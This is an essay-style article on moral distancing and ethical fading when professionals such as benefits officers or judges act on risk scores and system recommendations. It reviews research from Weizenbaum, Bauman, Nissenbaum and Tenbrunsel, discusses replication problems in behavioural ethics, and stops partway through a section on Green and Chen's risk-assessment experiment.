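# Moral distancing when professional decisions are presented as system outputs

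## What moral distancing through system outputs is

Moral distancing is a weakened sense that one's decision affects people and that one is responsible for it. Writers on bureaucracy and war have described it for decades, and since the early 1970s computer scientists and philosophers have argued that computers can cause it in the people who work with them. It matters in practice for professionals whose decisions start from a system output, meaning a score, label, ranking, draft or recommended action that a tool presents to them. For example, a judge may see a risk category before setting bail, a doctor may see a suggested diagnosis, and a recruiter may see a ranked list of applicants. These professionals may come to treat the judgment as something the tool produced, and so notice less of what is ethically at stake.

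Suppose a benefits officer opens the next file in her queue and sees one line at the top: "risk score 0.83, recommended action: suspend payment". She looks through the file for a minute, finds nothing that contradicts the line, and clicks to confirm. Now suppose the form had instead asked, "Will you stop this family's income?" The file, her legal powers and the effect of her click would be the same, but only the second wording mentions the family and the officer's role in stopping their income.

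If a risk score of 0.83 is a well-calibrated probability that a claim contains some irregularity (many risk scores are not probabilities), then about seventeen in every hundred families with that score have done nothing irregular. An officer who has to say whether a family will lose its income has more reason to work that out than one who has to confirm a recommendation.

Neither wording determines what the officer should do. Suspension may well be right, for instance if someone is collecting the money under a false name. She can reach the correct result without feeling any connection to the family, or the wrong one after agonising over the file, so the accuracy of her decisions is a poor guide to whether she noticed what they involved.

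### Where the officer's decision can fail

The psychologist James Rest thought that research on moral development paid too much attention to moral reasoning and assumed that good reasoning led to good behaviour. He proposed that moral behaviour needs four psychological processes. *The Ethical AI Lawyer* (Rogers and Bell, 2019) describes these processes and applies them to lawyers who use automated tools. Awareness, which Rest called moral sensitivity, means recognising which actions are possible, whom each would affect, and how those people might react. Judgment means deciding which action is the most moral. Motivation means putting the moral value above other values and intending to act on it. Action requires the willpower and social skill to carry out the choice.

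On a good day, the benefits officer manages all four. She sees that she could suspend the payment, call the claimant, ask for a missing document or pass the file to a colleague, and that a suspension this week might leave the family short of rent money. She weighs that against the public money at risk and concludes she ought to call first. Her queue is long and her manager counts closed files, but she decides the call matters more. Then she has to find the override field, write a justification, and stand by her decision when the manager asks why she didn't follow the recommendation.

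Suppose that awareness fails, and she sees only a recommendation and a button. She has no options to compare in making a judgment, because she sees one course of action and no one it would harm. Her motivation isn't tested either, because she sees no moral value to rank above her target for closed files. She may be brave enough to stand up to any manager, but nothing in front of her seems to call for it. Her principles and reasoning can be sound and still make no difference. Rogers and Bell draw a related lesson for education from the literature on Rest's model: training in ethical reasoning might not change whether people detect an ethical problem.

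Rest and his colleagues said explicitly that the components overlap and often operate at the same time, and that the model was a way to analyse a moral action rather than a sequence people follow when performing one. Concentrating on one component can also draw attention away from another. The dependence on awareness is therefore logical rather than chronological, and someone who misses the moral question at first can still notice it later. The officer may feel uneasy just after she clicks, or the claimant may ring in tears, and either can raise the question again.

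Critics think Rest's account is too rationalist. They argue that quick intuitions about care and harm, or fairness and cheating, drive most moral behaviour, and that conscious deliberation is rare. If they are right, there is probably more reason to worry about system outputs, because a number does little to trigger an intuition about harm.

Rogers and Bell suggest that software can dull lawyers' moral awareness because lawyers may assume it is value-neutral or incapable of error, and so scrutinise it too little. They add that a program that automates a series of steps works like a social script. If the script leaves out an ethically relevant factor, the person following it may not see that factor, and codification makes the script look more complete than it is. Large law firms already divide work so finely that individual lawyers can miss an ethical issue because they see only part of the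 work, and automation hides some tasks from them entirely. Rogers and Bell base these arguments on the literature on legal practice and did not measure any lawyer's moral awareness.

### Neighbouring ideas

Several things could explain the officer's click equally well. One is automation bias, which means following a system's output, or failing to look further, because one trusts the system too much. An officer with this bias may know exactly what a suspension would do to the family and still confirm it because she is sure the score is right.

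Blame avoidance is choosing a course of action because people will blame someone or something else if it goes wrong. An officer who does this has noticed that her decision could hurt someone and that people might hold her to account for it, whereas a morally distanced officer hasn't clearly noticed either.

Moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for how people avoid blaming themselves for harm they do, is harder to separate from moral distance. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin (2023), in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, distinguish the two by whether the person can fully grasp the moral situation. With moral distance, a real barrier between the person and the consequences limits that understanding. People who disengage have convinced themselves that they are doing no wrong because the usual principles do not apply to them. The two may occur together in practice,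 because distance makes it easier for people to convince themselves of this. Researchers cannot distinguish these states from the officer's click alone and need studies that vary trust, blame and awareness separately.

### From the Pentagon to the benefits office

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made an early version of the complaint in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972). He wrote, "No human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'". He had in mind military systems, such as the target selection programs of the Vietnam War. Teams of programmers built them over many years, and most had left by the time anyone relied on the result, so nobody understood the whole and decisions rested on criteria that no one could state. Weizenbaum compared the policy makers who used these systems to a bomber pilot, who works at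 an enormous psychological distance from his victims because he never sees their village. He thought the policy makers' position was more insidious because they kept the illusion that they were deciding.

Weizenbaum recalled that his father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written". But a son could read the text, imagine its author, work out that author's values and disagree. The Pentagon's systems had, in effect, no author to disagree with. Weizenbaum didn't think this was true of every program. Unless the code contained errors, a user who rejected a result from Mathlab, an early program for applied mathematics, was disputing a specific mathematical theory that anyone could examine. A benefits score that follows published rules is closer to Mathlab in this respect, while one produced by an opaque statistical model is closer to the Pentagon's systems.

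Weizenbaum also saw that the wording of a question matters. He wrote that an ordinary person asks whether a thing is good, whereas in technology the question is whether it will work. Mowshowitz (1977), in *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, similarly argued that as organisations rationalise their work around computer systems, policy issues become technical questions, and decision-makers analyse means when they might have explored ends.

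The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman gave the fullest account of distance, which he based on bureaucracy. In *Modernity and the Holocaust*, he argues that every ingredient that made the Holocaust possible was normal, in the sense that it fitted the priorities of modern civilisation. He also argues that cruelty becomes easier as the victim moves out of reach, then out of sight, then out of hearing. Bureaucracy adds further distance by breaking an action into a long chain of small tasks, judging each task by efficiency and cost, and leaving moral judgment to superiors, who praise subordinates for doing well what they were told to do. Somewhere along the chain, "moral dilemmas recede from sight", in a phrase that Villegas-Galaviz and Martin quote.

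Bauman's example is so extreme that applying it to a benefits office requires care. He warned against treating the Holocaust as the natural product of modern society, because that would make genocide almost indistinguishable from the suffering such a society causes every day. He also reported Nechama Tec's study of people who rescued Jews, in which class, education and religious denomination did not account for who helped. Organisation can make it easier not to see a victim, but some people still see the victim, and we cannot infer from Bauman's history how many benefits officers would.

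Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, moved the discussion from what the decision-maker sees to who answers for the harm. In 1996 she described four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies them to machine learning. First, many people build a system, so no one person stands out as the cause of a failure ("many hands"). Second, developers present errors as an unavoidable hazard of software ("bugs"). Third, companies claim ownership of programs but disclaim liability for them. Fourth, people make the computer a scapegoat. Once they have found one explanation for an injury, they tend to underestimate the part that humans played. Blaming the computer is plausible because computers now do tasks that people in positions of responsibility used to do. Nissenbaum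 compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal role but has no intentions.

Machine learning makes the excuses easier to believe. Any statistical model makes mistakes, and Cooper and colleagues point out that people can pass off an individual error as part of the expected error rate. In the benefits office, staff can treat a family whose benefits were wrongly suspended as one of the seventeen cases in a hundred that the system is expected to get wrong.

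Nissenbaum feared that no one would step forward to accept blame, whether from "genuine puzzlement or intentional avoidance". An officer who is genuinely puzzled about her part in a suspension may be experiencing moral distancing, while one who blames the computer to protect herself is avoiding blame, and the two problems call for different remedies. Because Nissenbaum wrote mainly about what happens after harm, the barriers she describes can also apply to an officer who fully understood her part when she made the decision and found an excuse later.

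Villegas-Galaviz and Martin combine these ideas in an account of moral distance in artificial intelligence, which they divide into two main kinds. The first, proximity distance, may be physical, temporal or cultural. As an example of physical distance, they write that Amazon rates its delivery drivers by algorithm and dismisses them by automatic email. A human assessor might once have driven the same routes and would have had to speak to a driver before dismissing them. Temporal distance lets people discount consequences far in the future, and with AI it also covers the gap between building a model and using it. Cultural distance arises when people build a system in one society and apply it in another. For example, only about one in twenty Spanish students gets the highest grade, so a program that converts grades mechanically will place a Spanish applicant too low in a country with more generous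 marking.

Bureaucratic distance also has three sources. In a hierarchy, people act against their principles because an authority requires it, and Villegas-Galaviz and Martin count deferring to an AI system as an example. Complex processes divide an action among many people, and an inscrutable model makes the process even harder to follow. Principlism is a blind attachment to rules, as when a university scores every applicant on the same variables to treat them equally and overlooks that one of them was caring for a sick parent.

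Villegas-Galaviz and Martin grant that distance protects against favouritism. A benefits officer who knew the family personally would be a worse judge of the claim in some ways. Their account is conceptual and offers no data. It also deals mostly with decisions that have no human in the loop, whereas the benefits officer has to click. Some of what they call distance has little to do with anyone's state of mind. The badly designed conversion harms the Spanish applicant however attentive the admissions officer is.

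### The claim as a chain

For a professional who still makes the decision, the claim has four steps. First, the output changes the decision frame, the kind of decision she thinks she is making, such as an ethical, business or technical one. The benefits officer stops asking whether this family should lose its income and asks whether 0.83 is high enough to act on. Second, the new frame makes her lose sight of the ethical side of the decision, which psychologists call ethical fading. Third, the output changes who feels responsible, partly because the interface can act as a "moral buffer", the engineer Mary Cummings's term for the psychological distance it puts between operators and their actions. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings urged designers to treat the degree of automation as a social and ethical matter as well as a technical one.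 Fourth, these changes alter the officer's conduct, so she confirms suspensions she would otherwise have questioned, or doesn't make a call she would otherwise have made.

Any of these steps could fail to occur even when the others do. The officer might picture the family vividly and still feel that the system, rather than she, had cut them off. She might feel fully responsible for her work but see only a file. Or she might stop noticing the ethical question but behave exactly as before because the rules leave her no choice. A study that records only how often people accept a recommendation therefore provides evidence about conduct, but not, by itself, about frame, attention or felt responsibility.

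Bauman described moral distance in bureaucracies that used no software. An officer working from a paper file in 1970 never met the family either, and she had a form to fill in and a supervisor to satisfy. To show that a system output adds distance, researchers therefore have to compare an officer who has the score with the same officer working from the same file without it. Comparing her with a social worker who visits the family at home would mostly measure the distance that the office created before anyone installed the tool.

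## How a decision stops being seen as an ethical one

The first two steps of the claim, a changed decision frame and the ethical fading that follows it, come from behavioural ethics, the study of how people actually make ethical choices. Its experiments on framing used pollution agreements, negotiations and games about money. None of them showed a professional a system output, so they can show that the process is possible but not that a risk score triggers it.

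*Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) uses the term bounded ethicality for systematic, predictable departures from a person's own values that the person doesn't notice. The term echoes "bounded rationality", Herbert Simon's name for the limits that make people's choices differ from their preferences. A benefits officer shows bounded ethicality if she cuts off a family without a thought and would be appalled to learn that she had done so. An officer who sincerely thinks the family's hardship is irrelevant may be wrong, but the term doesn't apply to her because she is acting on her own values.

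One way this happens is ethical fading, in which a person focuses on the features of a situation that matter for the task, overlooks the ethical ones, and so never applies values she would otherwise have applied. Rees and colleagues illustrate this with an adviser who has to recommend one of four investment funds from a chart of their returns over nine years. Most people, including sophisticated investors, pick a fund called Fortitude because it grew well with very little volatility. No honest fund could keep up such a record, and Fortitude's figures are the returns that one of Bernard Madoff's largest investors saw from his fraudulent fund. Like a risk score, the chart directs attention to the comparison it displays. But someone who fails to suspect fraud may know too little about markets, which is different from missing an ethical question.

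### From cue to frame to conduct

The process starts when people use a cue, such as a label, a target, a fine or the wording of a question, to work out what kind of situation they are in. Weber, Kopelman and Messick suggest in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas* that people ask themselves, explicitly or not, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?"

Once the benefits officer has a frame for a decision, she looks for considerations that fit it. In a business frame these are costs, gains and odds, and in an ethical frame they are duties and the people who might suffer. She then decides using only the considerations she has found.

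This differs from ordinary temptation. A tempted officer cares more about her target for closed files than about the family's hardship, but she would change her mind if the hardship were bad enough. An officer who leaves the family out of how she sees the decision gives its hardship no weight, so she would decide the same way however severe it became. In principle, researchers could distinguish the two by varying the severity of the harm and checking whether decisions change.

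Rees and colleagues cite experiments in which changing only the description of a game changed how people played it. Larrick and Blount had people play the same bargaining game under two descriptions, and players who "claimed" a share were more generous than players who accepted or rejected someone else's offer. In other experiments, people gave less in a game called "Wall Street" than in a "community" game with identical payoffs. Fading could explain this, but so could the players' expectations, because anyone who expects a Wall Street opponent to be greedy has a reason to give less.

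Theorists disagree about whether people can hold two frames at once. Some think that business can't be separated from ethics, and point to managers who consider profit and social duty together. The sociologist Erving Goffman thought that people may apply several frames to a situation but usually rely on a primary one. In *Ethical Blindness*, Palazzo, Krings and Hoffrage (2011) trace such blindness to rigid framing, which they attribute to both the person and her surroundings. If either Goffman's view or theirs is right, an officer could be able to see the family and still spend most of her day in a frame that leaves it out.

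### Before, during and after the decision

"The Ethical Mirage", a paper by Kristina Diekmann and three colleagues, explains why people who regularly overlook their own values often don't realize it. "Companies typically don't do bad things because they have bad people," Diekmann said in *We Aren't as Ethical as We Think We Are, Research Says* (2010), a news release about the work. The explanation divides a decision into three phases and a person into two "selves".

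In the prediction phase, people imagine what they will do, and their answer reflects the "should self", the part of them concerned with principles. In the action phase, the "want self" takes over, and practical concerns about what makes sense at that moment push out their values. In the recollection phase, the should self returns, and people remember their conduct as closer to their values than it was.

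A benefits officer says sincerely at her induction course that she would ring any family before stopping its money. On a Thursday afternoon with forty files left, she confirms one suspension a minute. When a friend asks on Saturday about her work, she remembers the two families she did ring. Neither what she said at induction nor what she remembers gives her any reason to think that something went wrong on Thursday.

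Ethical Systems' *Decision Making*, an overview that Tenbrunsel and Bazerman oversee, cites a study by Woodzicka and LaFrance as evidence for the first phase. They asked women how they would respond to sexually harassing questions in a job interview, such as whether people found them desirable. A majority predicted that they would refuse to answer, but everyone who actually faced the questions answered them. The study shows that people mispredict their own conduct under pressure. It is weaker evidence of fading, because a woman may know that the question is wrong and still answer for fear of not getting the job.

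The three phases also affect how much we can learn from surveys. When a professional says in a questionnaire that she would check a system's recommendation against the client's circumstances, she is making a prediction, and on this account her answer reflects her should self.

### The small fine

Much of the theory grew out of experiments about pollution. In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) asked participants to play a manufacturer in an industry that emitted toxic gas. Under pressure from environmentalists, the manufacturers had agreed to run costly equipment to limit the emissions, hoping to avoid legislation. Participants decided whether to keep to this voluntary agreement. Some learned they would face a modest fine for breaking it, and others that they would face no penalty.

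In their first two studies, Tenbrunsel and Messick found that a weak sanction produced less cooperation than no sanction at all. If manufacturers cared only about money, a small fine should raise compliance or leave it unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that running the equipment costs 100 and that a manufacturer who cheats has a one-in-five chance of paying a fine of 50. Cheating saves 100 with or without the fine, but the fine adds an expected cost of 10. A manufacturer who cares only about money would cheat in both cases, but would have slightly less reason to do so when there is a fine.

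They attributed this to how participants framed the decision. Participants tended to see an ethical question about pollution when there was no fine, but a business question about whether cheating was worth the risk when there was one. The fine was small enough that cheating was worth the risk. The second study, which looked at what kind of decision participants thought they were making, supported this explanation.

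The third study separated two effects. The signalling effect is how a sanction influences the frame people adopt, and the processing effect is how that frame influences their use of what they know about the sanction. The size of the fine and the chance of paying it matter to people in a business frame, because they calculate, but make little difference to people in an ethical frame, who don't. In the example above, a fine of 600 would bring the expected cost of cheating to 120, and a calculating manufacturer would comply. A weak fine prompts people to calculate but is too small to make complying cheaper than cheating.

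Tenbrunsel and Messick asked participants to classify a decision about toxic gas. The options included business, ethical, legal, environmental and personal, and 96% of participants chose business or ethical.

A much-quoted pair of figures probably comes from these experiments. The Dish's *Ethics In Business* reproduces a passage in which Tenbrunsel says that more than 94% of people behaved ethically when they saw a decision through an ethical frame, but only about 44% did when they saw the same decision through a business frame. She uses this difference to explain the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which managers at a contractor approved the launch against their engineers' advice after someone asked them to make a "management decision". She doesn't name the study there, but her description fits the 1999 paper, in which participants reported their frame and those who reported an ethical one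 cooperated more.

If that is the origin, the gap of 50 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of a frame on cooperation. Tenbrunsel and Messick recorded the frames that participants reported rather than assigning them, so more scrupulous people may have been more likely both to call the decision ethical and to keep the agreement. Someone who had decided to cheat also had a reason to call the decision a business one. Even if the frame caused the whole gap, a cue would have only a fraction of that effect, because it changes the frame for only some people. For example, a fine that moved 20 people in 100 from an ethical to a business frame would lower cooperation by 10 percentage points.

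*Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations*, a chapter on the drawbacks of sanctions, offers a rival explanation for the effect of the fine. It argues that punishing people for selfish behaviour undermines trust in other people's motives. A manufacturer who hears about a fine may conclude that other manufacturers would cheat without it, and may not want to be the only one paying for clean air. The frame data from the second study favour Tenbrunsel and Messick's explanation, but both processes could have occurred at once.

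A benefits office could create a weak sanction of its own, for example by sending an officer's name to her manager whenever she overrides the score. She might then start to ask whether an override is worth the trouble. This is a guess based on the 1999 experiments, in which participants played a game about factories and had no score to override.

### What a business frame changes

In *It's Just Business* (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2021), Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann addressed the weakness of the 1999 design by assigning the frames to participants. In five experiments, participants divided an imaginary $87 with a recipient who knew only that the pot held between $5 and $90. Participants told the recipient how much the pot held, and the main outcome was how far they misstated the amount.

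In the first experiment, 219 online participants watched one of three commercials from the same company, or no commercial. Those who saw the business commercial, for a workplace tablet, misstated the pot by $15.25 on average, compared with $5.76 for those who saw the ethical one, about a woman helping children communicate. But the average was $19.25 after a general smartphone commercial and $16.09 with no commercial, and neither was distinguishable from the business result.

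So the ethical frame made people more honest than they would otherwise have been, and the business frame didn't make them less honest. This doesn't fit well with the word "fading", which suggests that people start out seeing the ethical side and then lose sight of it. In this game, most people seem not to have seen it until something prompted them. If the same is true of benefits officers, a risk score may change little, because they were already handling the paper file as an administrative task. But if they normally start by thinking of the family, as people in a caring profession might, the score could draw their attention away from the ethical side.

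The second experiment examined how people think in each frame. Students described a picture of a stack of money, the Ten Commandments or a fish, then played the game and answered questions about their reasoning. Compared with the ethical group, the business group reported more weighing of costs and benefits, less concern for the recipient, and less abstract thinking about why they were making the allocation. The first two differences helped explain how much people misstated the pot, but the third did not reliably do so. The overall difference in honesty, about $9, was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

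The last three experiments, with 137, 151 and 210 online participants, added a prompt to each frame to see whether a different way of thinking would change the result.

| Prompt added to the frame | Business frame: misstatement without and with prompt | Ethical frame: misstatement without and with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh the costs and benefits to yourself | $21.89, $16.29 | $5.45, $22.88 |
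| Consider the recipient as well as yourself | $26.15, $12.85 | $6.42, $10.46 |
| Describe a Monday two years away instead of next Monday | $18.75, $7.77 | $12.05, $14.69 |

The cost-benefit prompt reliably changed conduct only in the ethical frame, where it removed that frame's advantage. Considering the recipient, or thinking about the distant future (a standard way to make people think more abstractly), reliably changed conduct only in the business frame. The cost-benefit result seems the most relevant to an officer with a risk score, since an officer can use the score in calculations. But the prompt asked people to weigh costs and benefits to themselves, so we can't tell whether the harm came from calculating or from thinking about oneself. An officer can also calculate on families' behalf, for example by working out how many of those with a score of 0.83 have done nothing irregular.

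The stakes were imaginary, and several key results were only just statistically significant. Participants who had just written a paragraph about making ethical decisions could also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The experiments compared business with ethics, whereas a risk score seems more likely to evoke a technical frame, with questions about accuracy and thresholds, and that frame may not have the same effects.

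### Four aids to self-deception

People generally want to think well of themselves. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) argue that people manage this through self-deception, acting in their own interest while falsely believing that they have upheld their principles. *Ethical Fading* identifies four things that contribute to this self-deception: euphemism, the slippery slope, errors about causation, and the limits of seeing a situation from one's own viewpoint. Tenbrunsel and Messick expect ethics training to have only limited effects because it ignores these factors. They wrote about organisations in general, so every application to an output screen below is an inference.

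Euphemism replaces a word that names the wrong with one that doesn't. Ethical Systems gives the example of "earnings management" for earnings manipulation. Prindle Institute's *The Dangers of Ethical Fading in the Workplace* describes interviews with US Army officers who had more requirements than they could meet, resorted to deception, and spoke of "hand-waving, fudging, massaging, and checking the box". The words "suspend payment" on the benefits officer's screen might work the same way. But the army officers used euphemisms for their own conduct, while a designer chose the benefits officer's words before she opened the file, so she can adopt a euphemism without deceiving herself.

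On a slippery slope, people accept a large wrong because they reach it by small steps. *Ethical Breakdowns* (Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, 2011) describes an experiment by Bazerman and Francesca Gino in which participants acting as auditors approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in a jar. They earned a percentage of the contents for each approval but paid a $5 fine if caught approving an exaggerated estimate. Over sixteen rounds, the estimates rose to the same suspicious level, gradually for some auditors and abruptly for others. Auditors were twice as likely to approve the final estimates after a gradual rise. The experiment measured only approvals, so it does not show whether the auditors stopped seeing the decision as an ethical one.

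In the benefits office, a manager might lower the score at which the tool recommends suspension from 0.95 to 0.90, then to 0.85. If the score is a calibrated probability of an irregularity, the number of blameless families in every hundred at the threshold rises from five to ten, then to fifteen. The officer might also cut her reading time from ten minutes a file to eight, and be down to one a year later. Each change looks small compared with the previous month's practice, and she has no occasion to compare it with how she started.

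People who misjudge causation can attribute a harm to something other than their own act. In another experiment that Bazerman and Tenbrunsel describe, some participants read that a drug company had raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. Others read that it had sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. Participants judged the drug company more harshly when it raised the price itself, even though patients paid more in the other version. A third group read both versions and thought that selling the rights was worse. The participants were judging someone else, so the experiment doesn't show how people see harm they cause through an intermediary. An officer might make the same mistake about her own conduct and think the score caused the suspension, although the payment would have continued if she hadn't clicked.

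The fourth aid is that people see a situation mainly from their own perspective. Tenbrunsel found in 1998 that negotiators who had a chance to win $100 misrepresented their information more than those who could win $1. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman suggest that the larger prize may have focused the negotiators on themselves, so that they stopped thinking about the other party, whereas the usual reading is that they weighed the reward and chose to lie. An output screen could have a similar effect if it shows the officer her queue, targets and closed files, but nothing about the claimant except a number.

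All of this concerns people who gain from what they do, and the benefits officer gains very little. She doesn't keep the family's money, but a quick confirmation saves her time, improves her count of closed files and perhaps spares her a hard choice. Gavazzi (2025) argues in *Beyond Good Intentions* that emotional needs and a desire for efficiency are among the interests that make practising psychologists lose sight of their ethical codes. The theory would then cover the officer too, but Gavazzi doesn't test the claim.

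### How reliable the research is

Behavioural ethics has had a bad decade, and its best-known failure is a 2012 paper which reported that people lied less if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form rather than the bottom. In 2020 its five authors, who included Gino, Bazerman and Dan Ariely, and two other researchers reported that they could not reproduce the effect. The journal retracted the paper in 2021, after Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, showed that someone had fabricated the data for the paper's experiment on drivers' mileage. In 2023 the bloggers alleged that someone had tampered with data in four papers that Gino co-wrote, including a different experiment in the signing paper. Gino denies wrongdoing, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025.

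Gino's work is closely tied to the rest of the field. She and Bazerman reviewed the field in *Behavioral Ethics* (2012), and the Ethical Systems page still lists one of her books, with a note that several of her publications have been retracted or are under review.

The framing results don't rest on Gino's data. Tenbrunsel and Messick published their sanction experiments in 1999, before her career began, and she did not co-author the experiments in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. The jar experiment is the most open to doubt of the results described above. The allegations about other papers don't show that anything is wrong with it, but its evidence for the slippery slope deserves little weight until an independent team replicates it.

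The *Journal of Business Ethics* study has a different weakness. Its second experiment used a picture of the Ten Commandments, an idea taken from a 2008 paper by Mazar, Amir and Ariely, which reported that people cheated less after trying to recall the commandments. A large multi-laboratory replication published in 2018 did not find that effect. The experiment's picture of money came from research on "money priming", the idea that reminders of money make people more selfish. That research also has a poor replication record. These problems may help explain why this experiment produced the unclear difference in honesty. The other four experiments used commercials or writing tasks instead of these pictures.

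Evidence can be weak even when none of its data has been discredited. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann believed they were the first to assign people to ethical and business frames and compare the effects on ethical decisions. Their study came more than twenty years after the original experiments, which Tenbrunsel had also worked on. Some evidence supports the finding that an ethical prompt reduces lying in a money game. The larger claim, that a business or technical cue makes people lose sight of values they would otherwise have applied, needs tests by people with no stake in the theory.

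### Whether people really don't notice

These results leave room to doubt the explanation, because people who say they never saw an ethical issue may have seen it clearly and prefer not to admit it. When a reporter asked Matthias Müller, then head of Volkswagen, about the device his company had used to cheat emissions tests, he called it a technical problem and said he could not understand why anyone saw an ethical one. He may have been sincere, but his company was in serious legal trouble, so he would have had reason to say this even if he did understand.

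Some of the field's own examples support the sceptic. Ford executives put the Pinto on sale despite crash tests showing that its fuel tank could rupture. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel suspect that few if any of them thought they were making an unethical choice, because they saw it as a business decision. Yet their article also quotes a Ford official who said that anyone raising the danger with Lee Iacocca, a senior executive, would have been fired. The official's account is of people who knew about the danger but kept quiet. The dictator game has a similar problem. Everyone who understated the pot had just read that it held $87, so they knew the figure they gave was false. They may have missed that giving it was an ethical matter, but the experiments can't distinguish people who missed this from people who saw it and didn't care about an imaginary recipient.

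People can have the facts that show something is wrong and still avoid drawing that conclusion. A trader who had wondered about Madoff's returns told reporters that he and his colleagues knew the returns were statistically impossible. "You'd stop yourself from wondering," he said. *Always the hero to ourselves* (Moore, 2016) describes an older experiment in which people heard recorded voices. Whether they believed a voice was their own depended partly on whether they felt good or bad about themselves at the time. Moore suggests that people disown their immoral acts through the same mental processes.

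Experiments on time pressure give the reply some further support. In three experiments reported in *Bounded Ethicality*, Kern and Chugh (2009) found that people made more unethical choices, such as favouring the use of insider information, when a situation was presented as a possible loss than when the same situation was presented as a possible gain. The effect disappeared when they had enough time. Someone who has deliberately decided to cheat has no obvious reason to stop when given more time, so Kern and Chugh attribute the effect to automatic responses. If they are right, time pressure from a long queue would matter as much as the wording on the screen.

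People also seem to respond when someone else names the ethical issue. In an experiment reported in *Ethical champions, emotions, framing, and team ethical decision making*, researchers planted a person in entrepreneurial teams to raise the ethical side of a decision. The teams became more aware of it and made more ethical choices. This fits with ethical fading, since people who had already noticed the issue would have learned nothing new. But speaking up may instead have made it embarrassing to keep ignoring what everyone had already seen.

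An officer who has a bad feeling about the second page of a file and confirms the suspension without reading that page is in much the same position as the trader. She can truthfully say she saw nothing wrong. Asking her afterwards won't distinguish her from a colleague who read the page and said nothing, but testing what each of them remembers about the family might.

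## How scores, screens and divided work narrow what the professional sees

An officer can't notice facts about a family that never reach her screen. By the time she opens a file with a risk score on it, other people have chosen what to predict, which facts to use, how to express the result, where to set the cut-off and what action to recommend. Each of these choices is partly ethical, and she usually doesn't see them being made.

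### From a person to a recommendation

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, describe many of these choices in detail because they built two risk tools for an experiment. One tool estimates the chance that a defendant released before trial will miss court or be arrested again. In the records of 47,141 released defendants, 20.3% missed court, 15.0% were arrested again, and 29.8% had at least one of these outcomes. About half of that last group had therefore missed court without a new arrest. Someone who sees only "60%" can't tell which outcome to expect, and the combined target treats a missed hearing as equal to a new arrest. A benefits tool that predicts "irregularities" could similarly combine honest mistakes with fraud.

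The tool uses five facts about each defendant: age, type of offence, number of earlier arrests, number of earlier convictions, and whether the person has missed court before. Green and Chen left out race and gender, as developers of such tools commonly do. The tool counts arrests against people who were not convicted, which may be unfair even if it improves the prediction. It also omits facts that can matter to a decision without helping to predict anything. For example, a judge might well want to know that a defendant has a disabled child before jailing him, even though this may not improve a forecast of rearrest.

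The tool then reduces the five facts to a percentage, shown in steps of ten. A nineteen-year-old who once missed a hearing and a fifty-year-old with a long record could both come out at 40%, as if the reasons for their risk didn't matter. The percentage also doesn't show how rough the estimate is. Given a random defendant who broke the terms of release and another who kept them, the tool ranks the one who broke them as riskier about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Green and Chen report that tools in actual use are about as accurate.

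A cut-off turns the percentage into a category or an instruction. Suppose a benefits score is a well-calibrated probability, p, that a claim contains an irregularity. Let C be the harm of suspending a blameless family and B the harm of paying an irregular claim. Suspension does less expected harm when p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C). A cut-off of 0.80 makes sense if a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a wrongful payment, and a cut-off of 0.90 if it is nine times as bad. If a manager lowers the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.80 because her investigators have spare time, she more than halves the weight given to protecting blameless families relative to preventing wrongful payments, but the officer sees only that more files are marked for suspension.

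Even a perfect prediction wouldn't settle what to do. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that a risk score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes. People often read a high score as advice to intervene, although it doesn't predict what intervening would achieve. *Triage Score* proposes scores that also account for the outcomes under each possible decision. In the benefits office, a claim with a score of 0.83 might only lack a payslip, which the officer could get by phone. Whoever wrote "recommended action: suspend payment" chose suspension over a phone call before anyone opened the file.

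When a language model drafts the advice, how the odds are described can also affect its wording. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), three raters judged 140 pairs of model responses to the same probabilities, described once as gains and once as losses. They rated the responses to losses as slightly more directive, meaning that they guided the reader more directly towards an action (3.55 against 3.23 on a five-point scale). Agreement between the raters was modest, and the ratings don't show whether anyone would act differently after reading the advice.

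### How a score could reverse a decision

The officer has lost information, and a score could also change how much she cares about the information she still has. A simple decision rule with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose she rates the risk of an irregularity, R, and the hardship that a suspension would cause, H, each from 0 to 1. She gives risk a weight of w and hardship a weight of 1 − w, and suspends the payment if w × R is greater than (1 − w) × H.

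For one family she puts the risk at 0.60 and the hardship at 0.70. Working from a paper file, she weights them equally. The case for suspension comes to 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 and the case against it to 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35, so the family keeps its income. Now suppose the same file has a risk score of 0.60 at the top. The score matches her own estimate, so it adds no information. But if seeing it raises her weight on risk to 0.6, the case for suspension comes to 0.36 and the case against it to 0.28, and she stops the payment. Any weight on risk above about 0.54 would have the same result.

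This is milder than complete ethical fading, which would give hardship no weight. With a weight of 0.6 on risk, she would still keep paying if she rated the hardship above 0.90.

A score can also reverse her decision by changing her estimate. If the score were 0.80 and she believed it, equal weights would give 0.40 for suspension against 0.35, and she would stop the payment. Anyone who saw only the suspension couldn't tell whether her estimate or her weights had changed.

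### Green and Chen's experiment

Green and Chen cite an earlier experiment in which 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence, and a low-risk one a shorter sentence, after seeing a risk assessment. It is unclear whether the students cared more about risk after seeing the assessment or only revised their estimates of it.

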